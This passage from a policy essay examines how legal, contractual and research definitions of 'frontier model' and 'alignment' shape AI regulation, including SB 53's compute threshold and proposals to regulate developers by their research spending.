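Regulating companies by their research spending is still an improvement on compute thresholds, because the leading companies spend so much that few of these doubts would apply to them. Research spending also changes more slowly than training methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the most powerful models of the next few years to pass any compute threshold that legislators set in 2025, so they worried that such laws would eventually cover too much. Kaplan's disclosure shows that California's law already covers too little, which strengthens the case for regulating companies.

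The proposal's main weakness is that it does not cover dangerous models from smaller developers. If a firm could spend $50 million to train a model that helps people make biological weapons, a threshold of $1 billion would exclude it, however precisely legislators defined "spending". Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no "very good answer". Anthropic's June 2026 proposal has the same weakness.

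Other plans also depend on defining "developer". Lawfare describes a proposal, under consideration in the executive branch, for an industry body whose rules would have the force of law for all "frontier AI developers". Somebody would first have to decide which companies these are.

### Drift in research, persistence in law

Researchers can change a term's meaning without anyone deciding to, as happened when "aligned" came to describe ordinary chatbots. Researchers who disliked the new meaning could keep using an older one in their own papers. The main drawback was that readers had to work out which meaning each author intended.

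A statutory number stays the same until somebody with authority changes it, even if everyone involved knows it is outdated. Since Kaplan's disclosure, California officials have had good reason to doubt that 10^26 operations identifies the most capable models, but they still cannot apply SB 53's duties for frontier models to a model below that threshold. The fixed number also lets companies plan a training run without worrying that the law will change with usage of the term "frontier model".

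The contrast is weaker for vague legal terms, because a court can extend or narrow them without changing the text. Research also has some fixed meanings. A dataset preserves what a particular group of crowdworkers considered "harmless" when they rated the answers, and researchers may keep training models on it for years. Anyone can stop using the dataset, but then they can't easily compare their results with earlier ones.

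Company policies and contracts fall in between. Anthropic's board can revise its thresholds alone, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI had to agree with each other. Revising quickly helps only if the revisions are good. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments, with no external standard to prevent it.

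The Center for Data Innovation expects legal definitions of frontier models to diverge further, and wants Congress to have the government's AI standards center develop a "dynamic definition" based on relevant capabilities. This would make the law more responsive to research, but companies would need notice of each change. Because the standards center would consult the private sector, developers would also have some influence over a definition that determines their duties.

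### Where the evidence is strongest

The contracts and statutes provide the best evidence that a definition matters, because they attach consequences to the term. A law that defined frontier models by relative capability would have covered more of Anthropic's leading models. Anthropic's legal duties would have been different, but this doesn't show that the narrower coverage made anyone less safe. The evidence about compute comes from Anthropic itself, and the best-known account of the profit condition for AGI comes from a news report rather than the contract.

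The published versions of Anthropic's policy show exactly when it changed, but not always why. A weak process can still produce a good decision. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release that model under ASL-3, but that the process behind the decision was "breaking down".

The scores for expert panels are the least certain because Microsoft and OpenAI replaced most of the terms that depended on their panel before it had ruled on anything. Designation's low score for advance notice relies on ARI, which campaigns for federal legislation and does not name the models the administration held back.

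In research, the link between the HHH criteria and InstructGPT's evaluation is well documented, but the effects of terms on careers and funding are mostly conjecture. Researchers could measure these effects by sending reviewers grant proposals that are identical except for the label "alignment", "safety" or "security", and comparing the scores.
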